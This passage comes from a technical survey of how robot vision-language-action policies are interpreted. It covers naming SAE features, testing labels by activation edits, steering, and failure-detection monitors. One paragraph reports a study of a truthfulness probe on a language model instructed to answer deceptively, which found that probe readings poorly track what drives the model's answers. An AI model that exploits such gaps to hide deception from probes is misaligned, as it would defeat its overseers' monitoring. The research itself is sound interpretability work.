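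A feature that rises from 0 to 1 at the event scores 1.65 on the step-up template, and so does one that rises from 5 to 6. A feature that stays at 5 scores 0, although a ranking by average activation would place it far above the one that rises from 0 to 1. A feature's score for an event is its best template average, and its overall score is the average over all events. Doubling a feature's activation doubles its score, so a feature with large changes in activation ranks above one with smaller changes that are equally well timed.

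To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues set one top feature at a time to zero throughout an episode and measured the percentage-point change in success rate on LIBERO.

| Features chosen by | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | −19.2 | −2.7 to −0.7 | −96.4 to −81.2 |
| Average activation near events | −4.2 | −2.2 to 0.0 | −96.4 to −96.2 |
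| Average activation over the task | −4.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 |
| Random choice | +0.7 | −1.0 to −0.3 | −23.4 to −0.7 |

On OpenVLA, ranking features by their timing around events evidently finds some that ranking by average activation misses, since the two kinds of ranking shared only 5% of their top features. On π0.5, ranking by events has no clear advantage, because single features in the backbone hardly matter and any highly ranked feature in the action expert is essential, whether or not it follows events.

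The OpenVLA result also has limits. In a milder test, Jin and colleagues reduced the top feature to 60% of its strength, and the success rate barely changed (72.5%, against 72.0% without the edit). Editing features chosen for an event in one task lowered success about as much in another task (drops of 17.8 and 17.3 points), so these features may contribute to reaching or grasping in general.

The method finds candidate features worth testing but doesn't name them. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each OpenVLA event in a short phrase, for example as an approach or a release, but they acknowledge that what the individual features mean is still unclear. A feature that rises when the gripper releases an object could be tracking the opening of the fingers, the end of the arm's descent or the imminent start of the next phase.

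### False names

Naming a dictionary of 10,000 features by testing each one against 20 logged quantities takes 200,000 tests. Even if no feature were related to any of the quantities, a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 200 matches by chance. Almost all of these would be on different features, so about 2% of the dictionary would get a false name.

Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests gives 0.00000025. This stricter threshold makes even one false match unlikely, but it also rejects many true but weak matches. Alternatively, researchers can accept a known share of false matches. If 2,000 tests pass at p < 0.001 and chance accounts for about 200 of them, roughly 10% of the matches are false.

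Both corrections require correct p-values, but p-values computed from robot logs are rarely correct because neighboring frames are not independent. Large logs also make trivial relationships statistically significant. With 100,000 independent frames, a correlation of 0.0104 has a p-value of 0.001, although it explains only about 0.01% of the variance. Requiring a minimum precision and recall prevents such matches from becoming names.

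Testing again on new episodes is more effective than either correction. If 200 features have false names by chance and each has a 0.001 probability of passing again, the expected number of survivors is 0.2. Shuffling the labels measures the chance rate directly, and in MIND's experiments no name survived when the labels were shuffled.

New episodes don't remove errors that recur in every episode. Probably the most common such error occurs when the log doesn't record what the feature represents, so the feature gets the nearest available name. The lid feature would be labeled "gripper closed", with high precision and low recall. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* found a feature in π0.5 that is active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp, and one in MolmoBot that varies with the position of the outside camera. A log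 of joint angles, gripper state and task phase has no column for either, but it would contain something correlated with each.

Low recall can mean that the name is too broad. One can check this by comparing the frames in which the feature fires with those in which the name applies but the feature doesn't fire. If a lid appears in every frame of the first group and is missing from most of the second, the name needs to be narrower.

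Correlated quantities can also match the same feature. In the earlier example, suppose the log also records the concept "object held", which is true in 600 frames, including 184 of the 200 in which the feature fires. For this concept, precision is 184 / 200 = 0.92 and recall is 184 / 600 = 0.31.

| Concept | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
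| Object held | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Both concepts meet MIND's minimum thresholds, and the rule selects "object held" because it has higher recall. This is often sensible because the rule favors the narrower of two names that fit. But the two concepts differ on only a few of the feature's firings, and if "object held" had not been on the list, "gripper closed" would have seemed just as well supported. Publishing the runner-up next to each name would show how close the choice was.

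A feature's name also depends on the SAE's training run. Ahmed and colleagues trained two dictionaries for OpenVLA from different random starts. The dictionaries shared 81% to 83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared features had the same name in both, so about 60% of named features recurred with the same name. In a similar test by Jin and colleagues, at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched between any two runs.

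### Reporting unnamed features

Readers learn little about a policy from a list of well-named features unless they know how much the list leaves out. Coverage can be measured as the share of the dictionary's features that have a name or as the share of listed concepts that have a feature, and the two can differ greatly. In MIND's experiments, under 0.4% of OpenVLA's features kept a name, while about half of the 74 concepts for LingBot-VLA's pot task had at least one feature.

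The number of named features can also overstate the number of distinct concepts when many features share a name. MIND's failure monitor for π0.5 in simulation reads 4,425 named features that represent only 31 concepts.

The share of the dictionary that has names counts common and rare features equally. Suppose that 40 of 16,384 features have names, or 0.2%, and that 50 features are active at a typical moment. If 5 of those 50 have names, the names cover 10% of the active features. Weighting each feature by its strength would better measure how much of the activation the names describe. A full account also includes what the SAE fails to reconstruct. MIND's dictionary left 19.5% of the variance unexplained on OpenVLA's Spatial suite, and its action-expert dictionary left 43% unexplained on one of the two real-robot tasks.

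Unnamed features should be grouped by why they lack names. Some never fire, and some fire in too few episodes to test. Others almost qualify for a name but fall below the precision floor, and the rest fire often but match nothing in the log. The last group is the most informative because it shows which quantities the log should have included.

Swann and colleagues examined a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA by hand and judged 95 of them (79%) interpretable, meaning that their activity consistently lined up with a recognizable event or visual state. They didn't test the descriptions on new episodes, so 79% is probably too high. Even so, the gap between 79% and MIND's 0.4% suggests that a person can describe many features that a fixed list of physical concepts misses.

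A policy may represent a concept even when no SAE feature is named for it. On the real robot, linear probes detected every concept on MIND's list in both parts of π0.5, with a median AUC above 0.99. In the backbone's dictionary, only 14 of those concepts had a named feature in one task, and only 6 in the other. The SAE may have spread the others over several features, none precise enough to be named for the concept on its own.

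## Testing whether the policy uses a labeled feature

Researchers test whether a policy uses a labeled feature by changing the feature's activation while the policy runs and checking whether the policy's actions change as expected from the label. For example, changing the activation of a feature labeled "gripper height" should affect the arm's vertical movement more than its sideways movement.

### Editing a probe's reading

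Suppose a linear probe reads a height from the activation h as w · h + b. The smallest change to the activation that moves this reading to a chosen target is

h′ = h + ((target − reading) / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If w = (3, 4), that sum is 25. Raising the reading by 0.10 m then shifts the activation by

(0.10 / 25) × (3, 4) = (0.012, 0.016),

and the reading rises by 3 × 0.012 + 4 × 0.016 = 0.10 m.

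The algebra of the edit guarantees that the probe will give exactly the requested reading, even if it was fitted to shuffled labels. The arm may still move as before, because its movement depends on what the later layers compute from the edited activation, so researchers have to measure the commands or the movement itself.

Buurmeijer and colleagues use this edit to keep a reading within a range. If the range is 10 to 15 cm, the edit raises a reading of 8 cm to 10 cm and leaves a reading of 14 cm unchanged. Adding one fixed vector to every activation is cruder, because a shift that raises 8 cm to 10 cm also raises 14 cm to 16 cm. Their probe takes the average over all tokens as input, so each edit adds the same vector to every token. They prove that this is the smallest total change that moves the average as required.

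In a swap, researchers replace the activation's component along w with the component from another recorded state, called the donor. The new reading is therefore one that the network has produced. The rest of the activation still comes from the original state, so the combination may be unlike any the network produces.

### Erasure, clamping and sensitivity

Erasure removes the component along the probe's direction:

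h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

For h = (2, 1), the dot product w · h is 10, so erasure subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). After erasure, the probe reads b for every input. Since b may be far from any normal reading, a gentler version sets the reading to its average. If the policy uses the quantity, its actions should stop responding to it.

Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value while the robot runs. Clamping an SAE feature with direction u from strength α to c gives h′ = h + (c − α)u. Setting c to 0 switches the feature off, as Jin and colleagues did with their event features. Ahmed and colleagues set c to 1.5 times the highest strength the feature reached while they fitted the SAE.

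Sensitivity measures the effect of a very small edit. It is the derivative of an output f, such as the commanded vertical velocity, along the probe's direction:

S = ∇f(h) · w / ‖w‖

In the example, w / ‖w‖ = (0.6, 0.8). If the output's gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step along the probe's direction raises the output by 0.4 times the step's length. If the gradient is (4, −3), then S = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the same step leaves the output unchanged, however accurate the probe is.

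Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller introduced this measure for continuous concepts in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2018). A regression concept vector is the direction found by regressing a measured quantity, such as the size of cell nuclei in a tissue image, on a network's activations. The derivative of the classifier's output along that direction shows how the output responds to the concept.

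The same method works for a robot's logged quantities, but a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. A gripper command that switches between open and closed may barely respond to a small change and then flip under a larger one.

In language models, a probe's weights can differ greatly from the model's sensitivities. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

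Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally large sets of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A large change in a probe's reading therefore can't replace a measured change in behavior.

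### Edits that changed what robots did

Buurmeijer and colleagues first added multiples of a probe's direction to one layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST. Larger edits usually produced larger changes in the six continuous movement commands, but the gripper command responded less consistently.

They then applied the range edit to π0.5 while it controlled a robot. They compared the edit with the unedited policy, with rewritten prompts, and with value vectors, an earlier method that changes a network's behavior by overwriting its activations.

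| Preferred outcome | No edit | Prompt | Value vectors | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle (real robot) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender (real robot) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real robot) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

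The bottle test used 100 starting positions, and each of the others used 50 attempts per method. In the real-robot tests, the robot still picked up an object under every method, so the edit changed which grasp or object the robot chose without disabling it.

These labels describe choices, but another simulated test used a physical quantity, the height to which the robot lifts an object while carrying it. The researchers set either a maximum of 10 cm or a minimum of 20 cm. The edit greatly increased the share of attempts that met the limit and kept task success high, while prompts had no meaningful effect. When the researchers instead drew up to 100 action chunks at each query and picked the best, fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded in meeting the height requirement, whichever limit they set. Simply clipping the output commands also worked well.

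Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report a control that applies an edit of the same size in a random direction. Their edit steers better than the baselines, but that comparison doesn't directly test whether the effect is specific to the probe's direction. Still, a general disturbance would be unlikely to make the policy favor the mug's handle or choose the safe object every time.

Ahmed and colleagues included the missing controls when they clamped named features in OpenVLA. They ran the policy on tasks they had not used to fit or name the features, starting from six to eight initial states in each of three LIBERO suites. For each feature named for a movement, they measured the share of steps on which the policy commanded that movement. For 12 of 14 movements, clamping one feature raised this share from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. For displacements, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm from its unclamped position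 within 20 steps.

| Movement (LIBERO suite) | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction | All features with the name | Direction fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (Goal) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +y (Goal) | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −x (Spatial) | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Down (Object) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

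For the 12 movements, clamping other active features to the same multiple or using random directions of equal length raised the share by at most 0.08. A direction fitted to the movement labels by ordinary regression worked about as well as the SAE feature, so how the direction was found mattered little here.

The two weaker results were both for downward movement. Summing all the features with that name raised the share to 1.00, which suggests that the policy spreads this command over several features. But for movement along −x, summing lowered the share from 0.99 for one feature to 0.20 for all the features with that name.

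### Readable quantities that edits did not move

Bhardwaj and colleagues set a stricter standard for steering, under which an edit succeeds only if the policy then acts as it would if the quantity actually had the new value. To test this, they edited π0.5's activations to add 0.2 of forward progress and compared the resulting action with the action at the corresponding later moment in the demonstration.

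The test failed in two ways. The edited actions remained far from the later ones, and the progress injected at layer 0 did not persist, since separate probes at every later layer gave the same progress estimates as before. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is readable but not steerable, but note that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit. Layer 0 was also a questionable place to test whether the policy uses progress, since its probe had barely responded to changes in the instruction.

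Whether a policy uses a labeled feature can depend on the layer. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a search at several depths of MolmoBot's backbone for edits that would flip the gripper command. The command became more readable with depth, reaching an R² of 0.86 by layer 20, and stayed readable in later layers. By layer 28, however, the edits flipped it no more often than a control edit did. The flip rates are rough because they come from only 29 edits per layer.

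MolmoBot's design likely explains this. Each action-expert layer reads from the backbone layer at the same depth, so an edit at backbone layer 28 can affect only the last few of the action expert's 36 layers. The earlier layers may have largely determined the gripper command already. The information in the late backbone could be left over from earlier backbone layers, where the policy did use it.

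Simple physical systems allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows exactly what a prediction requires. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the energy reading with one from another state, ran the network for one step, and correlated the change in its output with the difference in energy. The correlation was −0.01, and the swap had no more effect than a random edit of the same kind.

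They next trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The same swap, using the same probe, now changed the output in line with the donor's energy, with a correlation of 0.97.

The second result is less surprising than the first, because the researchers trained the new output to compute something equivalent to energy, and it doesn't show that the original network ever used energy. The comparison does show that a decoding score can be perfect whether or not the network uses the decoded quantity. The original task doesn't require energy, since the current angle and velocity already determine the next state. A robot policy may likewise encode a quantity that its next command doesn't require. Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters, showed the same pattern, with an R² of 0.92 for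 conserved quantities and a correlation of only 0.06 under the swap.

Studies of instructions report similar gaps. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probes identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in policies that behaved largely the same under different prompts. Jiang and colleagues found that changing the target's name altered the action predictions inside their policies, even though the robots mostly still targeted the original object. Use can therefore be a matter of degree, because information can influence a policy too weakly to decide the outcome.

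### Beliefs and commands

An activation can represent the policy's estimate of its current state or the command it is about to issue. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls the first "belief" and the second "action", and editing one should have different effects from editing the other.

Suppose a wrist is at 0° and the task requires 30°, so the policy commands a 30° turn. If an edit raises the policy's estimate of the current angle to 20°, only 10° seem to remain, so the command falls to 10°. The command moves in the opposite direction to the edit. Raising a feature that represents the command itself should instead make the wrist turn further.

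The researchers tested whether MolmoBot's action expert uses its wrist code. They could not edit the code by adding one fixed vector because it is curved. Instead, they trained a small network to map activations onto a circle and back, moved the point on the circle by 20° or 40° in either direction, and added the resulting difference to the activation. Each edit applied to a single query in the middle of an episode. Across 28 tests in seven scenes, the commanded rotation opposed the edit by 0.33° for each degree of edit, with a spread of 0.08°.

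Applying the edit at every query for 32 steps turned the wrist the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle. If the policy were simply correcting the error in its estimated angle, the wrist would end up turning by 1.0 times the edited angle, because that movement cancels the edit and makes the estimate match the goal. But if each of the four queries had corrected a third of the remaining error, the wrist would have covered only 1 − 0.67⁴, or 80%, of that distance. The wrist moved farther, so either the correction isn't proportional to the error or the edit changed something besides the estimated angle.

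The reversed response is evidence that the policy uses the wrist code, because edits to a code it ignored would have had no consistent effect on the command. A researcher who counted only movement in the direction of the edit would have recorded a failure. If the policy uses a feature whose label describes the current state, editing that feature should usually cause the same correction as a real change in that state.

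Compensation may also explain why the mug in Jeong and colleagues' experiment ended up farther from its plate after they lowered the distance reading. A policy that underestimates the remaining distance would stop short.

To edit a command, the MolmoBot researchers worked backward from the output. For each state, they searched for a vector δ to add to the action expert's activation that would minimize

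w₁ (gripper command − target)² + w₂ (arm command − current pose)² + w₃ (change in arm command between steps)² + λ‖δ‖².

The terms reverse the gripper command, hold the arm still, keep its movement smooth and limit the size of the edit. The paper calls this method pullback. It uses the output's gradient, so it doesn't depend on a probe or activation labels.

At layer 32, the edits nevertheless pointed from the open-gripper activations toward the closed-gripper activations, and vice versa. A single direction accounted for about 70% of the variance in the edits and was enough to read the commanded gripper state almost as well as the full activation. In this case, the direction for reading the command is largely the same as the direction for changing it. The researchers scored the edits on the policy's decoded commands but didn't execute those commands, so the experiment doesn't show whether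 the robot would have released or grasped an object successfully.

A feature that seems to represent a command can also produce a reversed response. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for upcoming movement along +x. The share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. The researchers then compared the feature with the gradient of the action, the direction that most increases movement along +x. Every direction they had chosen for predicting a decision, including probes fitted with labels, pointed partly against the corresponding gradient, with cosines from −0.08 to −0.26. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a naming error.

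Flow matching suggests one possible reason, which the paper doesn't test. At refinement time τ, the network receives a draft x of the action and must produce a correction toward the final action A. With the mixing formula from the section on misleading scores, that correction is (A − x) / (1 − τ). As that section showed, a feature that represents the draft can predict the final action well. But clamping such a feature to a higher value would change the network's representation of the draft, not of the robot. The representation would indicate that the draft already goes further along the +x axis, so the network would produce a smaller correction.

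Researchers can keep the edit in place to help determine whether it changes the policy's estimate of the wrist angle or acts as a reversed command. A policy compensating for a false wrist angle should stop once the estimated angle reaches the goal, while a reversed command would keep pushing the arm. Researchers can also turn the wrist itself by 20° in the simulator and compare the policy's response with its response to a 20° edit. Similar responses would be strong evidence that the edited code is the policy's estimate of the angle.

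### When an edit fails although the policy uses the quantity

An edit can leave behavior unchanged for several reasons besides lack of use.

| Possible reason | Control |
|---|---|
| Other directions carry copies of the quantity | Edit or erase every direction from which a new probe can still read it |
| The edit is in the wrong layer or on the wrong tokens | Replace the whole activation there with one from another episode |
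| The code is curved | Move along the curve, as in the wrist experiment |
| The edit is too weak | Increase it to the size of natural changes |
| The robot corrects the effect at later queries | Record the first commands after the edit as well as the final movement |

Copies of a feature seem to be common. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, removing a single SAE feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. Liao and Cao treat their estimates of how much a policy uses a feature as lower bounds, because changing one direction leaves any other copies intact.

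Replacing a layer's whole activation shows whether the layer can influence the behavior at all. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded the activations of two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the policy performed another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes.

On a real robot, the arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the roles reversed. Random directions of the same length caused the switch in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 attempts. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts. These layers affect where the arm goes, so a failed probe edit there would suggest that the chosen direction or its size was wrong. If replacing all the activations had no effect, a failed probe edit would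 not show whether the policy uses the quantity.

The size of a probe-based edit depends partly on how the researcher fitted the probe. The edit's length is the desired change in the reading divided by ‖w‖, so it is 0.10 / 5 = 0.02 in the earlier example. A weaker ridge penalty usually gives larger weights. If it doubled them to (6, 8), the same change in the reading would need an edit half as long, even though the policy had not changed.

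The formula also gives the shortest edit that produces the new reading, so a real change in height that raised the reading by 0.10 m would move the activation at least as far. The distance between activations recorded at the two heights is a better guide to how large the edit should be. Buurmeijer and colleagues observed weaker effects in later layers and suggest that activations are longer there, which would make an edit of fixed length relatively smaller. In π0.5, even steering along the gradient required an edit a fifth as long as the activation to raise the share of steps along +x from 38% to 88%.

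### When an edit succeeds for the wrong reason

A large edit can push the network into states that never occur in normal operation. Clamping a feature to 1.5 times its observed maximum can show that its direction is able to drive the arm, but not that the feature drives it at ordinary strengths. In one π0.5 experiment, a clamp raised the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 1.00 and lowered task success from 1.00 to 0.00. Researchers should also test edits within the feature's natural range. If the policy uses the feature, larger edits in that range should have larger effects.

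Random directions of the same length control for general disruption, but a feature can easily have a larger effect than they do if the network ignores most directions. Clamping other active features to the same multiple is a stricter control. The output also has to remain sensible. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flipped answer only if the model still produced a valid "True" or "False", which it did in every case. For a robot, the equivalent would be smooth commands within the joint limits and normal performance on parts of the task that don't involve the edited quantity.

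A drop in task success is especially weak evidence for a label because many edits cause one. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of the single-feature removals in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cut success by 50 percentage points or more. X-VLA, another policy in the same study, failed completely when the researchers set any one layer to zero. If removing a "gripper height" feature makes the robot fail, that supports the label only if the failures involve errors in height.

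An edit can also change more than the feature's label suggests. On DROID recordings, editing along one direction flipped the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts in π0.5 and MolmoAct2, but it also disturbed the arm's joint commands 2.4 to 4.3 times as much as edits that could use every direction. This is a demanding comparison, because the search for the unrestricted edits explicitly penalized arm movement. A direction with such side effects might represent the start of a grasp, in which the arm and gripper act together. Measuring only the gripper would miss these side effects, so researchers should record every output and compare the intended change with the others.

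A flexible search for an edit may find a vector that changes the policy's output without changing the labeled feature. At layer 32 of MolmoBot's action expert, pullback edits pointed from the open-gripper activations toward the closed-gripper ones. At layer 9, the edits flipped the gripper command but did not point that way. A flipped command is therefore not enough to show that the edit follows the direction the policy normally uses to encode gripper state. Comparing the edit with the difference between activations from real open and closed states tests this.

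Finally, editing a feature can change the output automatically when the labeled quantity is nearly the same as the output. Liao and Cao found that swapping linear momentum changed a network's next-state prediction, with a correlation of −0.71. Momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities the network predicts, so they attribute the change to this overlap and don't count it as use. A label for end-effector position could have the same problem in a policy that outputs target positions. One control is to predict the label from the output alone. If a linear fit succeeds, an edit along the label's direction may change the output only because the two are linearly related.

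## Whether labels hold on new tasks and real robots

Most of the labels described so far come from one policy in one simulator or dataset. Whether they hold elsewhere is really three questions:

- Does a fitted probe still read correctly in a new setting, with its weights unchanged?
- Does a new probe, fitted in the new setting, find the same kind of structure?
- Does editing the feature still change the policy's actions in the same way?

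Refitting a probe is the easiest test to pass, because the new weights can adapt to whatever changed. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* refitted its probes when it moved from simulation to DROID. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed probes to tasks absent from the fitting data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) applied a fixed probe to a different disturbance of the camera image.

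| Study | New setting | Fixed probe or name | Refit | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Real recordings, two more policies | No test | Similar structure for four quantities | Edits flip the gripper command, but no robot executed it |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | New tasks, a real arm | Still detects failures on new tasks | Works again on the real arm | No test |
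| Mahato and Ren | Shifted camera image | Much weaker | No test | No test |
| Ahmed and colleagues | New starting states, a new task, two more policies | Some names hold | New names in each policy | As named in OpenVLA, reversed in π0.5 |

### The MolmoBot analyses on DROID

The MolmoBot study ran MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on the same real recordings, with one frame per camera at each query. It used 3,321 queries from 100 episodes for position and wrist orientation, and about 2,000 pick-and-place episodes for distance.

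| Quantity | MolmoBot in simulation | Three models on DROID |
|---|---|---|
| End-effector position | R² of 0.92 (backbone) and 0.998 (action expert) | R² of 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Wrist orientation | R² of 0.31 (backbone) and 0.87 (action expert) | R² of 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Edits that flip the gripper command | One direction carries about 70% of their variance | One direction carries 31% to 59% |
| Distance | Two nearly perpendicular directions | Two directions again, clearer in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 |

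The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the orientation labels and some of the layers differ. MolmoBot was also at a disadvantage on DROID because it was trained only on simulated images.

To compare the models, the researchers projected each model's activations onto its own probe directions. They then rotated, reflected and rescaled one model's points to match another's as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes alignment. The aligned points were most similar for the gripper and least similar for wrist orientation. Similarity was always higher than for shuffled data, where it was at most 0.02 for the gripper and distance and 0.11 to 0.18 for the other two quantities.

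Some of this agreement is guaranteed, as the paper acknowledges, because the probes for all three models predict the same labels. For a single quantity, the similarity equals the squared correlation between two probes' outputs. Suppose two probes each have an R² of 0.8 and their outputs are related only through the true value. The outputs then correlate at √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.64, even if the models have nothing in common beyond encoding the quantity. A stricter comparison would subtract the true value from both outputs and align what remains.

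The evidence for an open wrist arc is also weaker on real data. In one recording, an operator turned a real robot's wrist through 163°. The activations of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 traced an open semicircle, but a circular code would look almost the same over that range. In π0.5's action expert, the arc appeared only with fixed noise and at an intermediate refinement step.

### The grasp point as a stand-in for the object

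The distance result on DROID is weaker than the others because it uses the distance to the later grasp point in place of the distance to the object. In simulation, the researchers changed the distance by moving the object while the arm stayed still. In a real recording, the distance changes only because the arm moves. Far states mostly come early in the approach, and near states mostly come just before the grasp. One direction for "still traveling" and another for "about to grasp" could therefore produce much the same pattern as two codes for distance.

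The grasp point also comes from the arm's later path. A model could predict it from how such movements usually continue, even if its estimate of the object's position were wrong. Finding two directions in all three models makes it less likely that the split is specific to MolmoBot or its simulator, but it doesn't confirm that the directions encode distance to the object. Placing an object at measured positions in front of a stationary real arm would test this directly.

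### Progress as an alarm

A label can be useful even if the policy doesn't act on it. A runtime monitor reads activations while the robot works and raises an alarm when they suggest trouble. Bhardwaj and colleagues failed to steer π0.5 by editing its progress signal, but the same signal worked well as a detector of unfamiliar situations. Their score compares the probe's reading φ(z), the share of the task that remains, with the share expected at that time:

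s(t) = φ(z) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful episode. If successful episodes last 100 steps, 0.4 of the task should remain at step 60. A reading of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot seems to be behind schedule.

They tested the detector on six simulated tasks from VLABench, a manipulation benchmark. Partway through an episode, they added noise, blur, a color shift or an occlusion to the camera images. In one test they fitted every detector on three tasks and scored it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 ways to split the tasks. In another they trained the supervised baselines on only two of the four disturbances. The strongest baseline came from *SAFE* (2025), which trains a small network on a policy's activations to predict failure. Another baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an activation lies from ordinary ones.

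| AUC per episode | Progress probe | SAFE | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.719 |
| New disturbances | 0.960 | 0.894 | Not reported |

The progress probe did better than SAFE on disturbances that were not in SAFE's training data, probably because SAFE needs labeled examples of disturbed episodes, while the probe needs only ordinary episodes.

*Progress Probes P²* applies the same idea to task failures. In simulation, with three of six VLABench tasks held out, the progress probe and SAFE separated failed from successful episodes about equally well (AUC 0.900 and 0.896). SAFE was better at identifying which time steps came after a failure (0.866 against 0.794).

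Bhardwaj and colleagues used 120 attempts by a real Franka arm at six tasks, such as putting a knife in a bowl. Half of the attempts failed. On held-out tasks, the progress probe reached an average AUC of 0.81 per time step. FAIL-Detect, which flags activations that would be unusual in successful episodes, was next best at 0.69, and SAFE reached 0.60.

The real-robot results for familiar tasks are harder to interpret. The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but averaging its six per-task scores gives 0.72 and 0.76, which reverses the order. The reported averages may pool time steps from all tasks. On a task of pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.84 when its fitting data excluded the task but 0.26, far worse than chance, when they included it. The paper attributes the low score to failures that are hard to see, but that doesn't explain the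 high one. Each task had only ten failures, so the per-task scores are uncertain.

Other details limit the claim of generalization. The held-out tasks were new to the monitor but not to the policy, because the researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on all of them. The score also rises automatically in any episode that runs long, so a simple timer would catch many failures too, although late. The researchers don't report a timer baseline. At a false-alarm rate of 5% in simulation, the progress probe detected 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

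### MIND's failure alarm

Ahmed and colleagues built their alarm from named SAE features. For each feature, MIND records whether it is on, how often it was on during the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers into a failure score, and the alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a weighted sum, MIND can also list the concepts that contributed most to it.

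The main test used π0.5 on four LIBERO tasks, each from a different suite. The researchers moved the objects by up to 13 cm and rotated them by up to 45°, which made about 30% of attempts fail. The held-out data had new object layouts but the same tasks. The baseline was the same kind of alarm fitted to the full activations.

| | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
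| Failures caught | 99% | 95% |
| Successful episodes with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The difference in AUC is within the margin of error, so the named features evidently preserve nearly all the information this alarm uses. They also gave half as many false alarms at the chosen thresholds.

This alarm, built from the named features, responds to more than elapsed time. It went off 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, while a timer set to go off once an attempt had outlasted 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps. The researchers also tested the OpenVLA names on a tenth task that they had not used for fitting or naming. Some state names and some decision names held there, while none of the controls produced a name.

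The results on a physical robot were much weaker. In 19 attempts to put a pot and lid on a stove and 22 attempts to stack cups, the named features reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, and the full activations reached 0.74 and 0.61. The confidence intervals all included chance. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so few frames showed a failure. An alarm variant they had chosen in advance did better on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

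Detecting a failure is also easier than explaining it. MIND gives its record of named concepts to a language model, which writes a short diagnosis. The diagnosis had the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. In some stove attempts, features labeled as holding the lid fired even though the hand had never grasped it. The readings alone can't show whether those labels were wrong or the policy mistakenly represented the lid as held.

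Some physical labels may predict failure better than others. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tested several signals from π0.5 on LIBERO. The confidence of a probe for movement direction predicted failure best, while probes for the gripper's state were weaker predictors.

### Camera changes and false warnings

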